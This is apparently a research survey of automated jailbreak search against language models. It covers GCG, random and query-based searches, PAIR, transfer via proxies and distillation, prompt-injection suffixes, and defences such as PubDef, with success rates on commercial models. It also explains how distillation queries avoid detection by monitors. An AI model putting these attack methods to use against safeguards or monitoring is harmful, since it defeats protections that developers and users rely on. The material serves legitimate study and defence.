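# Jailbreak attacks that need no proxy model, and defences against them

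## How an automatic search for a jailbreak works

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give output its developer has tried to block. People found the first ones by hand, by trial and error. Since 2023, researchers have also had effective programs that search for them. Such a program proposes a text, measures how close it brought a model to the unwanted output, changes the text and tries again.

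The target model is the one the attacker wants to defeat. In a transfer attack, the program does all its measuring on a proxy model, which the attacker controls and uses in place of the target, and sends only the finished text to the target. A query-based attack uses the target's own responses to improve the text step by step. The difference matters for defence because a developer might stop jailbreaks from carrying over between models and still leave its own model easy to attack directly.

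### The safeguards

Developers build a chatbot in two stages (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *One Leak Away*). First they train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Then they train it further on example answers and human feedback to teach it to hold a conversation and decline certain requests. Teaching it to decline requests is called safety training, and it makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) cite a conjecture that any training which weakens a behaviour without removing it leaves some prompt that can bring the behaviour back, and they consider their results consistent with it.

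Many systems add a safety classifier, a separate model that screens the chatbot's inputs or outputs. If it flags a text as unsafe, the user gets a stock refusal. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, whose weights are public, takes a written policy and a message and labels the message safe or unsafe. An attacker who faces both safeguards has to get past them with the same input.

### A score for near misses

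A search needs a way to tell which of two failed attempts came closer to working. It can use the probabilities that a language model computes as it writes. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, appends it and repeats. The logarithm of a token's probability is called its log-probability.

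The usual search objective starts from a target text, some words the attacker would like the reply to begin with. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the target text. The loss is the negative log-probability of the target text given the prompt:

$$L(x) = -\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Each term in the loss is calculated with the earlier target tokens already in place. The search tries to lower the loss, and a loss of zero would mean the model is certain to produce the target text.

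For example, a tea shop's chatbot might refuse to write poems. A customer asks for a poem about tea and wants the reply to begin "Here you are", which we can treat as three tokens. The model might give "Here" a probability of 0.02 as the first token, since it nearly always starts with "Sorry". After "Here", it gives "you" a probability of 0.5, and after "Here you", it gives "are" 0.9. The whole phrase has probability 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.009. With natural logarithms, the loss is 3.91 + 0.69 + 0.11 = 4.71.

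Suppose the customer adds a word to the request, and the probability of "Here" rises to 0.10 while the other two probabilities stay the same. The probability of the whole phrase is then 0.045, and the loss falls to 3.10. The chatbot will almost certainly still refuse, and if it always picks the most likely token, its reply may not change at all. But the customer can tell from the lower loss that the added word helped, and can keep it while trying further changes.

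In published attacks, the target text is typically an affirmative opening, "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. A model that has begun by agreeing to the actual request will usually go on to fulfil it. Zou and colleagues didn't use an entire forbidden answer as the target because that would limit the search to a single request and to one wording, when many would work. They didn't use "Sure" alone because a prompt that changed the subject to a joke would score just as well.

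A low loss usually means the jailbreak works, but not always, because a model can produce the agreeable opening and then refuse in the next sentence. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) measured how much this affects success rates in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*. Their search on the open model Llama 2 succeeded 42% of the time in its plain form and 80% in its full form. The plain form chose the candidate with the lowest loss, and most of the gain came from instead keeping a varied set of candidates and testing which of them drew a full answer. The fixed opening can also be a problem because the target model might usually agree in different words. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaced it with an objective that scores the replies a model is likely to give, and roughly doubled the success rate of the same search method on Llama 2 7B and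 Llama 3 8B.

### Compliance and exact strings

An attacker may want compliance, meaning any reply that makes a reasonable attempt at the request, or an exact string, in which every token must match. A success rate for one is a poor predictor of the other. Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, with a set of tasks for each. Its exact strings run from 3 to 44 tokens. The attack success rate on such a benchmark is the share of tasks in a set that the attack achieves within its budget.

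AutoPrompt, an older search method used for comparison, got the open model Vicuna 7B to comply with 95% of requests but to produce only 25% of the exact strings. The gap is wider for AutoDAN, a program that breeds variations on jailbreaks people have written. Nurlanov and colleagues list it at 90% for compliance on a 7B Vicuna model. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) adapted it to exact strings in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, and it produced 1 out of 574 on an earlier version of that model.

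Making a model output an exact string is useful to an attacker when software acts on what the model writes. If a particular line of output makes a payment or calls a plugin, the attacker needs the model to produce exactly that line. Someone who only wants forbidden information usually doesn't need an exact string.

### What the attacker can see

How well a search can steer depends on what comes back after each attempt. There are roughly four cases:

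- **Weights and gradients.** The attacker has a copy of the model and can compute anything inside it, including the gradient, which tells how the loss would respond to a small change in the input. Everyone has this access to a model with public weights.
- **Token scores.** The model runs on the provider's servers, and the provider returns log-probabilities along with the text. The tea shop's customer would read off 4.71, then 3.10.
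- **Reply text.** The customer gets two refusals, perhaps identical, and has to guess whether the added word did anything.
- **One bit.** The customer learns only whether the system blocked the message. I.e. "blocked", and then "blocked" again.

The literature has no settled names for these. Nearly everyone calls the first white-box. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call the second black-box with logits, while *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls it grey-box. Nasr and colleagues group the last two, a full written reply and a bare label with no confidence score, as "generation only". This difference matters for a search, because a written refusal can hint at what triggered it. Tan and colleagues add a no-box case, in which the attacker gets no feedback from the target.

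The same product can give more than one level of feedback. When Hayase and colleagues studied OpenAI's moderation service in early 2024, it returned a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harmful content. They ran their search on the scores. The flag alone would have given an attacker very little indication of whether a change to the text had helped.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

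The method that made automatic search practical against safety-trained models is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023. It needs white-box access. It leaves the user's request alone and appends a suffix to it, 20 tokens long in the standard set-up, which begins as filler. Then it repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix. This yields a rough estimate, for each position and each token in the vocabulary, of how far the loss would fall if that token stood there. Keep the 256 most promising tokens per position, which leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible single-token changes.
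2. Draw 512 of those changes at random. Make each one in its own copy of the suffix, run the model on every copy and compute the true loss.
3. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start the next round from it.

The estimate in the first step is rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and a token cannot change by a tiny amount. The method therefore has to check its guesses, and each check means running the model. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single-token changes in each round. That is too many to check, so the method uses the gradient to shorten the list.

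In the tea shop example, suppose three changes make the shortlist and their true losses are 4.9, 4.2 and 3.1. The search keeps the third because its loss is lowest, even if the gradient had ranked it last. The first change increased the loss, although the gradient had predicted a decrease.

Little of this was new, since AutoPrompt already combined a gradient shortlist with exact checks. But AutoPrompt picked one position in advance and tried replacements only there, whereas GCG compares replacements across all positions in every round. This change raised the success rate for making Llama 2 7B produce exact strings from 3% to 57%.

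The standard run lasts 500 rounds with 512 candidates in each, so one suffix takes 256,000 loss evaluations. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, give the same count per request. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, put the cost of that many queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo at $18 and judged it unrealistic for an attacker. The attacker would also have to obtain the loss from a provider that returns only some of its scores. The query budget, the number of calls an attacker may make to the target, is therefore a large part of what any later method has to improve on.

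### Only the shortlist needs gradients

Only step 1 uses the gradient. Steps 2 and 3 use the value of the loss, which an attacker can work out from token scores without having the weights. Hayase and colleagues based their own attack on this difference. They also called the gradient "a rather weak signal", which is why GCG needs the exact checks.

If the signal is so weak, a search that proposes random changes should work about as well, and in some tests it does. Nurlanov and colleagues compared GCG with the plain form of their random search on Llama 2 7B, using the same suffix length and amount of computing. GCG succeeded on 45% of requests and random search on 42%, a gap smaller than the reported uncertainty. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, replaced only GCG's gradient proposals with random ones. On the small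 open model Qwen3-4B, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the original about 25%. They studied prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads on someone else's behalf, so the result is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

Guidance seems to help when queries are scarce. Sitawarin and colleagues got a 26% success rate on Llama 2 7B from a random search limited to 25,000 queries, about a tenth of GCG's count, and 48% from a version that took its proposals from a proxy's gradients. Taking these numbers together, I think gradients speed up the search more than they expand what it can eventually find. But the experiments cover only a handful of small models, and nobody has run the comparison on a large commercial model, whose gradients are unavailable anyway.

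GCG remains a common baseline. *AnchorRep* (2026) still runs it with the 2023 settings, and reports that even with full white-box access it succeeds on only 5% of requests to Llama 3 8B, against 77% for a Mistral model. Its suffixes also tend to be gibberish, which makes them easy for existing defences to spot, as Turbal, Metevier and colleagues note in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026). *Claudini* (2026) counts more than thirty descendants of GCG, most of which minimise the same kind of loss, and used AI agents to devise new ones. With white-box access, the best of these new attacks beat GPT-OSS-Safeguard on 80% of held-out test queries, compared with 48% for the strongest existing method.

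### What carried over in 2023

GCG could not run on GPT-4 or Claude because their weights are secret, so Zou and colleagues attacked them by transfer. They ran GCG on two sizes of Vicuna, an open model descended from Meta's Llama, and added up the loss over both sizes and 25 requests so that the search would favour a suffix that worked for all of them. A single text that works across many requests is called a universal jailbreak. They then appended this suffix to 388 new requests and sent these to commercial models.

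The figures that later papers quote are 46% on GPT-4, 66% on Google's Bard and 2% on Claude 2, for suffixes made on Vicuna. The details are less tidy. Those numbers count a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked, and the search behind some of the four also used Guanaco, a second family of open models. With suffixes from Vicuna alone, the rates are lower:

| Model | Request with no attack | Better of two suffixes made on Vicuna | Any of four suffixes made on Vicuna and Guanaco |
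|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Bard) | 0.0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Each attempt on PaLM 2 also had eight chances to succeed, because the model's replies varied and the researchers counted the attack as successful if any of eight replies complied with the request.

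Even so, a text developed on a small free model got GPT-4 to comply with a third of the requests, and the attacker sent GPT-4 no queries while developing it. Zou and colleagues suspected that similarity between models explained much of the pattern. Vicuna's makers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it was in effect a rough copy of GPT-3.5, and it had no comparable link to Claude. The loss curves are consistent with this explanation. Transfer to other models improved for about the first half of the run and then declined, while the loss on the open models kept falling slowly, because past some point the search was fitting the text to quirks of the proxy.

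Later attempts have mostly been less successful. Chao and colleagues tested GCG suffixes from Vicuna on newer versions of the commercial models and found success rates of 57% on GPT-3.5, 4% on GPT-4 and Gemini, and 0% on two Claude models. They used one suffix per request and a stricter judge of success, so not all of the drop is due to safer models. In 2026 Hofer and colleagues tested prompt injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B against other models. Fewer than 2% worked on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but up to 7.7% worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22% to 36% on larger Qwen models. For exact strings, transfer seems close to hopeless. Hayase and colleagues got 0% in every pairing they tried, including from one size of Vicuna to another.

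### Three kinds of helper

Many attacks involve a second model, which is not always a proxy of the kind Zou and colleagues used and can do any of three jobs.

A proxy model can replace the target for the whole search, so that the target receives only the finished text. This is called a transfer attack, and whether it works depends on how alike the two models are. A transfer attack doesn't have to use gradients. Nurlanov and colleagues use none, but when they attack GPT-4 and Gemini, they run their search on a group of open models and send the resulting text to the target, so theirs is a transfer attack just as GCG's was.

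A proxy model can filter candidates before the target scores them. In PAL, the attack from Sitawarin and colleagues, an open model supplies the gradients and produces 128 candidates per round, then uses its own loss to cut these to 32. The target scores the 32, and the search keeps one based on the target's loss alone. Greedy Coordinate Query, the attack from Hayase and colleagues, can use a proxy in much the same way. A bad proxy wastes queries on poor candidates, but it cannot lead the search to a text that works only on the proxy, because the target's loss determines the choice in every round. A defence that only disrupts transfer would leave that feedback intact.

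An extra model can also write the prompts. Chao and colleagues built PAIR, in which one language model drafts a jailbreak in ordinary prose, reads the target's reply and a judge's verdict, and then revises the draft, using at most 90 queries in their standard set-up. The writing model resembles a human attacker more than the target, since success is not measured on it and it does not need to share any of the target's weaknesses. PAIR is therefore a proxy-free attack, meaning a query-based attack that uses no stand-in for the target at any step, even though it uses an extra model throughout. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) makes the same distinction, separating attacks that optimise on a surrogate's gradients from attacks that have a language model write the prompts.

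Attacks are classified by where the search gets its feedback, so the same program can fall into either category. Chao and colleagues took prompts that PAIR had developed against GPT-4 and sent them unchanged to GPT-3.5, where 65% worked. Although a language model wrote the prompts, this was a transfer attack because the search used feedback from GPT-4 rather than GPT-3.5.

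## Attacks carried over from public models, and defences meant to stop them (2016 to 2023)

Researchers divided attacks into transfer attacks and query-based attacks years before anyone tried either on a chatbot. The early targets were image classifiers, which give a picture a label such as "cat" or "lorry". The attacker makes an adversarial example, a picture changed so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier returns a wrong label. To keep the change invisible, researchers usually limit how far each colour value can shift, and they call this limit $\epsilon$. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) sets it at 8 steps out of 255 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in 10 classes, and 4 steps for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

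An attacker with a copy of the classifier can find such a picture easily. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value, nudges every value in the direction that makes the right label less likely, trims any change larger than $\epsilon$, and repeats. Since colour values can change by tiny amounts, the gradient is a much better guide here than in GCG.

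### From transfer to queries

An attacker without a copy of the target can run PGD on another classifier, the proxy, and hope that the picture fools both. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, credit Nicolas Papernot and colleagues with first demonstrating this threat, in 2016. The proxy has to do the same task as the target, but it can have a different design. The attacker can also train a new proxy, as Papernot's group did by sending pictures to the target and training on the labels it returned.

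Transfer attacks are much better at making a classifier give any wrong label than a chosen one. Yanpei Liu and colleagues reported in 2016 that images built to produce a particular wrong label almost never produced it on a second model, unless the attacker had optimised them on several proxies at once. That makes sense, because a targeted attack needs both models to make the same mistake, while any mistake will do for an untargeted one. Fenaux and colleagues still test only untargeted attacks because these are easier. Language models show a similar pattern, as exact strings almost never carry over between them.

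Two attacks from 2017 avoided the problem by working on the target directly. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, needs the target's confidence scores. It raises one colour value slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the two scores:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $f$ is the attacker's loss, computed from the scores, $e_i$ picks out the colour value and $h$ is the size of the nudge. The formula estimates the gradient without access to the weights, but it needs two queries for each colour value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so a full gradient would take 6,144 queries. ZOO therefore updates only some of the values at a time.

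The Boundary Attack, by Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge, needs only the classifier's predicted label. It starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original, rejecting any step that makes the classifier get it right. The final picture looks like the original, but the classifier still gets it wrong. To force a chosen label, the attacker starts from a picture that already has that label.

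### Defences aimed at transfer

The best-known defence for classifiers is adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues put into its standard form in 2018. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current model and teaches it to label the attacked pictures correctly. This defends against white-box attacks, and therefore also against transferred ones. However, it takes a lot of computation, and in Sitawarin and colleagues' comparison it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 11 to 18 percentage points.

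DVERGE (2020) and TRS (2021) aim more narrowly at transfer. Both use an ensemble of classifiers that vote, and train the members to have different weaknesses so that a picture that fools one may not fool the others. DVERGE trains each member on the features that mislead the rest, while TRS penalises members whose gradients point the same way. Even with adversarial training added, neither beat the best adversarially trained single model on CIFAR-10. Under transfer attacks, DVERGE kept 59.6% accuracy, TRS 66.7% and the single model 68.8%. On CIFAR-100, TRS kept 39.1% against the single model's 32.8%, but DVERGE was hard to train.

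### PubDef

PubDef, from October 2023, trains one model instead of an ensemble against attacks made using public models. Its first author, Chawin Sitawarin, also led the work on PAL, the proxy-assisted query attack, the following year.

Sitawarin and colleagues argued that researchers had spent years defending against an unrealistically strong attacker, and that this had reduced their models' accuracy on normal inputs. They instead assumed an attacker with white-box access to every public model for the task, but no ability to train or fine-tune one. This attacker can submit pictures "to the target model but cannot run query-based attacks". They ruled out query-based attacks partly because, in settings such as authentication or malware detection, a failed attempt gets the attacker caught immediately. Elsewhere, they expected other defences to stop these attacks, for example by returning only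 a label, limiting the rate of queries or watching for suspicious patterns in them.

Under these restrictions, the attacker has a finite list of options, each a public model paired with an attack algorithm. Sitawarin and colleagues treated the choice among these options as a zero-sum game in which the defender's payoff is accuracy on the attacked images. In the simple version, the defender trains one model against each option and then chooses among those models.

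As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are two public models, A and B. A defence trained against A correctly classifies 95% of pictures attacked through A but only 50% of those attacked through B, and a defence trained against B does the reverse. If the defender always runs the same defence, the attacker can use the other public model and hold accuracy to 50%. If the defender picks between the two defences with equal odds for each picture, accuracy averages 72.5% whichever model the attacker uses. Sitawarin and colleagues solved a real game of this kind with four public models and PGD, and the best random mixture gave 73.0% accuracy.

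A defender can do better by training a single model on all the options together. The training loss is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[ L(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{i} \pi_i \, L(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv},i}), y) \Big]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the defended model, $x$ an ordinary picture, $y$ its correct label, $x_{\text{adv},i}$ the same picture after attack option $i$, and $\pi_i$ the weight on that option. Nobody has an efficient way to compute the equilibrium of this larger game. But simply giving the four attacks equal weight produced a model with between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy against each of them, far above the 73.0% from random mixing.

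The loss resembles that of adversarial training, except that the attacked pictures come from the public models and don't depend on $\theta$, so the developer can make them once, before training starts. The researchers estimate that a 50-epoch run takes about half as much compute as adversarial training.

For each dataset, the researchers collected 24 public models, half trained normally and half for robustness, and 11 attack algorithms, giving 264 possible attacks. PubDef trained on only three or four of these. They grouped the public models by training procedure (normal, corruption-robust, and two kinds of adversarial training), took one model from each available group and attacked it with PGD. Leaving out the corruption-robust group or one of the adversarial groups lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by around 30 points, while training on all 24 models instead of four raised it by only about one.

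The table gives accuracy on ordinary pictures, followed by accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 attacks.

| Dataset | No defence | Best adversarial training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0.0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0.0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0.0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / about 62% |

The paper gives the last figure variously as 62%, 62.3% and 63.0%. PubDef's accuracy was only 1.7 to 7.6 points lower against the worst attack overall than against attacks it had trained on. Attacks built on several public models at once did no better than the best attack built on one. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transfer attacks are much more alike than researchers had assumed, perhaps because they occupy a small part of the space of possible perturbations. Perturbations from adversarially trained models did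 tend to point in similar directions, though those from normally trained models did so less.

### PubDef against queries

Sitawarin and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker breaks their assumptions. With the weights, PGD reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%. Without them, they used the Square attack, a random search that reads the target's confidence scores. They ran it with and without a defence from Qin and colleagues (2021) that adds random noise to make the scores less reliable. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with the stronger of two noise levels:

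| Defence | No attack | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Best adversarial training | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Noise alone | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarial training with noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef with noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

A model defended against transfer attacks got 88.6% of pictures right under the worst of 264 such attacks, but only 8.8% after 1,000 queries to the model itself. The two tests followed different procedures, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But a model with adversarial training still got 67.3% right in the same query test, so the test wasn't impossibly hard. At least for classifiers, a defence against transfer gave very little protection against an attack that searched by querying the target.

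PubDef with noise has the best result in the last column, so the proposal to divide the work between two defences was reasonable. But most of the protection against queries came from the noise. Adding noise to an undefended model did nearly as well as adversarial training, and PubDef added about 14 points to that. The combination therefore depends on the noise, which a determined attacker may be able to average out by repeating queries.

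The reasons for excluding queries are also weaker for a chatbot than for a login system. A user whose request is refused can normally rephrase it and try again, and many people do this innocently, so the developer has to rely on limits and on detecting suspicious query patterns.

### Which jailbreaks carry over

PubDef's finding that a few attacks can stand in for hundreds leaves open what makes an attack carry over. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) examines two possible factors for language models: how well the jailbreak works on the source model, and how similar the source and target models are.

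They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters, on the same 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 requests. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it met the forbidden request. The jailbreak's strength is the average of the ten scores, and its success is the highest. If the tea shop's chatbot writes a full poem in three replies out of ten and refuses in the others, the jailbreak has strength 0.3 and success 1.

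To compare two models, they fed 10,000 harmless prompts to both and recorded each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. For each model, they listed every prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, the other prompts with the most similar activations. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one model's lists. For example, if the models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Because the prompts are harmless, this measure doesn't depend on what the models refuse.

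Angell and colleagues then checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another. Predictions were better between similar models, and never poor between very similar ones. They were also good for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for good prediction. Similarity and prediction quality were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The study measured prediction quality here, not the share of jailbreaks that transfer, so a pair can score well even if few jailbreaks succeed on the target.

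In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked instead at what a transferable suffix does inside a model. For each of four small models, they ran GCG on 100 requests with 100 random seeds per request, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. Their analysis uses the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Earlier work had found that adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less.

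For a refusal direction $v$, the "suffix push" measures how far the suffix moves a request away from refusal:

$$\Delta = \langle a_{\text{request}}, v \rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}}, v \rangle$$

where $a$ is the model's activation at the end of the text. A larger push went with more transfer in all four models. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and by about 35 on Llama 2. By contrast, it helped only slightly if the new request resembled the one the suffix was made for.

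The researchers then rewarded GCG for a larger push, which raised the success rate across requests on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1%. This supports the idea that the push contributes to transfer, although nearly all attempts still failed.

Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked fairly often on Qwen 2.5, which was easier to jailbreak, but suffixes made on Qwen rarely worked on Llama. A likely explanation is that a suffix strong enough to jailbreak the harder model is more than strong enough for the easier one. Similarity between the models can't explain the difference, since it is the same in both directions. Ball and colleagues compared only this pair of models, and so few suffixes worked from Qwen to Llama that they couldn't find out what the successful ones had in common.

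### Within a family and across families

In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) attacked models that developers had fine-tuned to ignore instructions hidden in documents. Ordinary GCG rarely succeeds against these models. Their method, Checkpoint-GCG, first finds a suffix that works on a version saved early in the fine-tuning, when the defence is still weak. It then uses that suffix as the starting point for attacking the next saved version, and repeats this until it reaches the finished model.

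They used it to make one universal suffix on a defended Llama 3 8B, then sent it unchanged to Meta-SecAlign-8B, a defended model released by Meta and built on Llama 3.1 8B. The suffix worked in 63.9% of cases. Suffixes made on defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B. A universal suffix made with ordinary GCG also scored 0%, even when it was made on the Llama proxy.

The ordinary suffix scored 0% on new prompts even for the model it was made on, so it had no strength to carry over. The Checkpoint-GCG suffix scored 75.3% on the same test and lost only 11 points on the released model. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that transfer depends on both strength and similarity. But Llama 3 and 3.1 are very closely related, and the two defences were successive versions of the same method. The attack's goal was also easy to carry over, since the hidden instruction was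 only to print the word "Hacked".

An attacker who doesn't know which model family the target resembles can optimise a suffix on models from several families. Nurlanov and colleagues could do this with models that split text into different tokens, because their random search uses no gradients. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, a suffix optimised on Llama 2 alone succeeded for 31.7% of requests, and one optimised on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together succeeded for 51.2%. On GPT-4 Turbo, the same three models did slightly worse than Llama 2 alone (12.2% against 14.6%), but replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 in the group raised the success rate to 22.0%. The percentages fit a test set of 41 requests, in which case 12.2% and 22.0% differ by four requests.

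Nurlanov and colleagues also found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the proxy, Llama 2, but those of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to the commercial models. They think the longer ones fit quirks of the proxy, as GCG's suffixes seem to have done late in the 2023 runs. This suggests a limit to using strength to predict transfer. Angell and colleagues measured strength on a fixed set of prompts that nobody had tuned to the source models, whereas a search that keeps raising a prompt's strength on one proxy may be adding strength that doesn't carry over to other models.

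### Copying the target first

If similarity helps, an attacker could try to make a proxy more similar to the target. Angell and colleagues did this by distillation, training one model to imitate another's outputs. They collected a target's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions and fine-tuned a model from another family on them. To preserve the proxy's ability to refuse, they added 5,120 of its own refusals to the training data. They sent the target no harmful requests during this stage.

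The experiment covered three pairs of models. In the largest pair, Qwen 2.5 14B learned to imitate Gemma 2 27B, and the similarity between them rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or roughly from 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to 59. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the proxy became more successful on the target, both those from the fixed set of known jailbreaks and new suffixes generated with GCG on the distilled proxies.

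Angell and colleagues conclude that similarity causes transfer, and that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text rather than gaps in their safety training. The experiment clearly shows that distillation helps the attacker. It's less clear that similarity is the reason, because distillation changes much else about a model, and the rise in transfer during training didn't closely follow the rise in similarity. All the targets were open models of at most 27 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how much a small proxy would gain from imitating a large commercial model.

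The method is difficult for defenders for two reasons. First, PubDef assumes that attackers cannot train their own proxy, and its developers listed training one on the target's labels as a way around it. Distillation does the same with text instead of labels. Second, although the attacker has to send the target tens of thousands of queries, each is an ordinary question, so a monitor looking for harmful requests or for many small variations on one prompt would have nothing to flag. The method is still a transfer attack, because the attacker searches for the jailbreak on the proxy.

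### Transfer to recent commercial models

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that transfer still works. They fine-tuned a model to write jailbreak prompts, optimised the prompts on Qwen 2.5 14B and sent them unchanged to other models. On average, 20.8% succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the study appeared in November 2026, all three companies had newer models.

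These rates don't show how much the proxy contributed, because the prompts were already jailbreaks before optimisation and Wu and colleagues give no success rates for the original versions on the commercial models. They do give them for open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, where the original prompts succeeded 21.4% of the time and the transferred ones 41.2%. The gain on the other open models in their main comparison was similar or somewhat larger, so the proxy probably helped on the commercial models too.

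One version of the search looked for prompts that worked reliably on the proxy, and the other looked for prompts near a point where the proxy's behaviour changes quickly. The first version was more successful on the proxy, but the second was more successful on every model the prompts were transferred to, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it scored 25.5% against the first version's 16.1%.

Other results are less favourable to the attacker. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests jailbreaks hidden in an image sent with the request. With a 7-billion-parameter proxy, the new attack succeeded 26% of the time on GPT-5, compared with 24% for the requests without an attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 30% without an attack. The researchers attribute these results to the difference in size between the proxy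 and the targets, but lacked the resources to use a proxy large enough to test this.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports that DSN, a suffix attack it classes as white-box and transferable, had success rates of 94% on GPT-3.5, 13% on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4. Hofer and colleagues' prompt injections also transferred poorly to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Together, these results suggest that suffixes made on small open models now work poorly against the better-defended commercial systems. Prompts in ordinary language, like those from Wu and colleagues, seem to transfer better, although no study here compares the two under the same conditions.

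### Keeping the defence secret

A transfer attacker has to choose a proxy without seeing how the target responds, so a developer might benefit from hiding how it has defended its model, or whether it has defended it at all. Fenaux and colleagues tested the effect of hiding whether a model is defended. They ran the tests on image classifiers, using nine transfer attacks and 181 models.

They found that attackers did best when their proxy matched the target. Against defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, the strongest attack using an undefended proxy raised the error rate by 4.6 points, while the strongest using a defended proxy raised it by 17.2 points. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended proxies, so they considerably underestimated the danger to defended models. PubDef's evaluation avoided this mistake because half of its 24 public models were robustly trained.

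To find out what secrecy is worth, Fenaux and colleagues compared two games. In one, the attacker and defender choose at the same time. In the other, the defender announces its choice and the attacker responds. This table gives the target's error rate on ImageNet under one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended proxy** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
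| **Defended proxy** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender has to announce which model it runs, its best choice is the defended one. The attacker then uses a defended proxy, and the error rate is 36.41%. If the choice can be kept secret, the defender does best to run the undefended model at random about 22% of the time, so that an attacker who always uses a defended proxy sometimes has the wrong proxy. This lowers the expected error rate to 36.07%.

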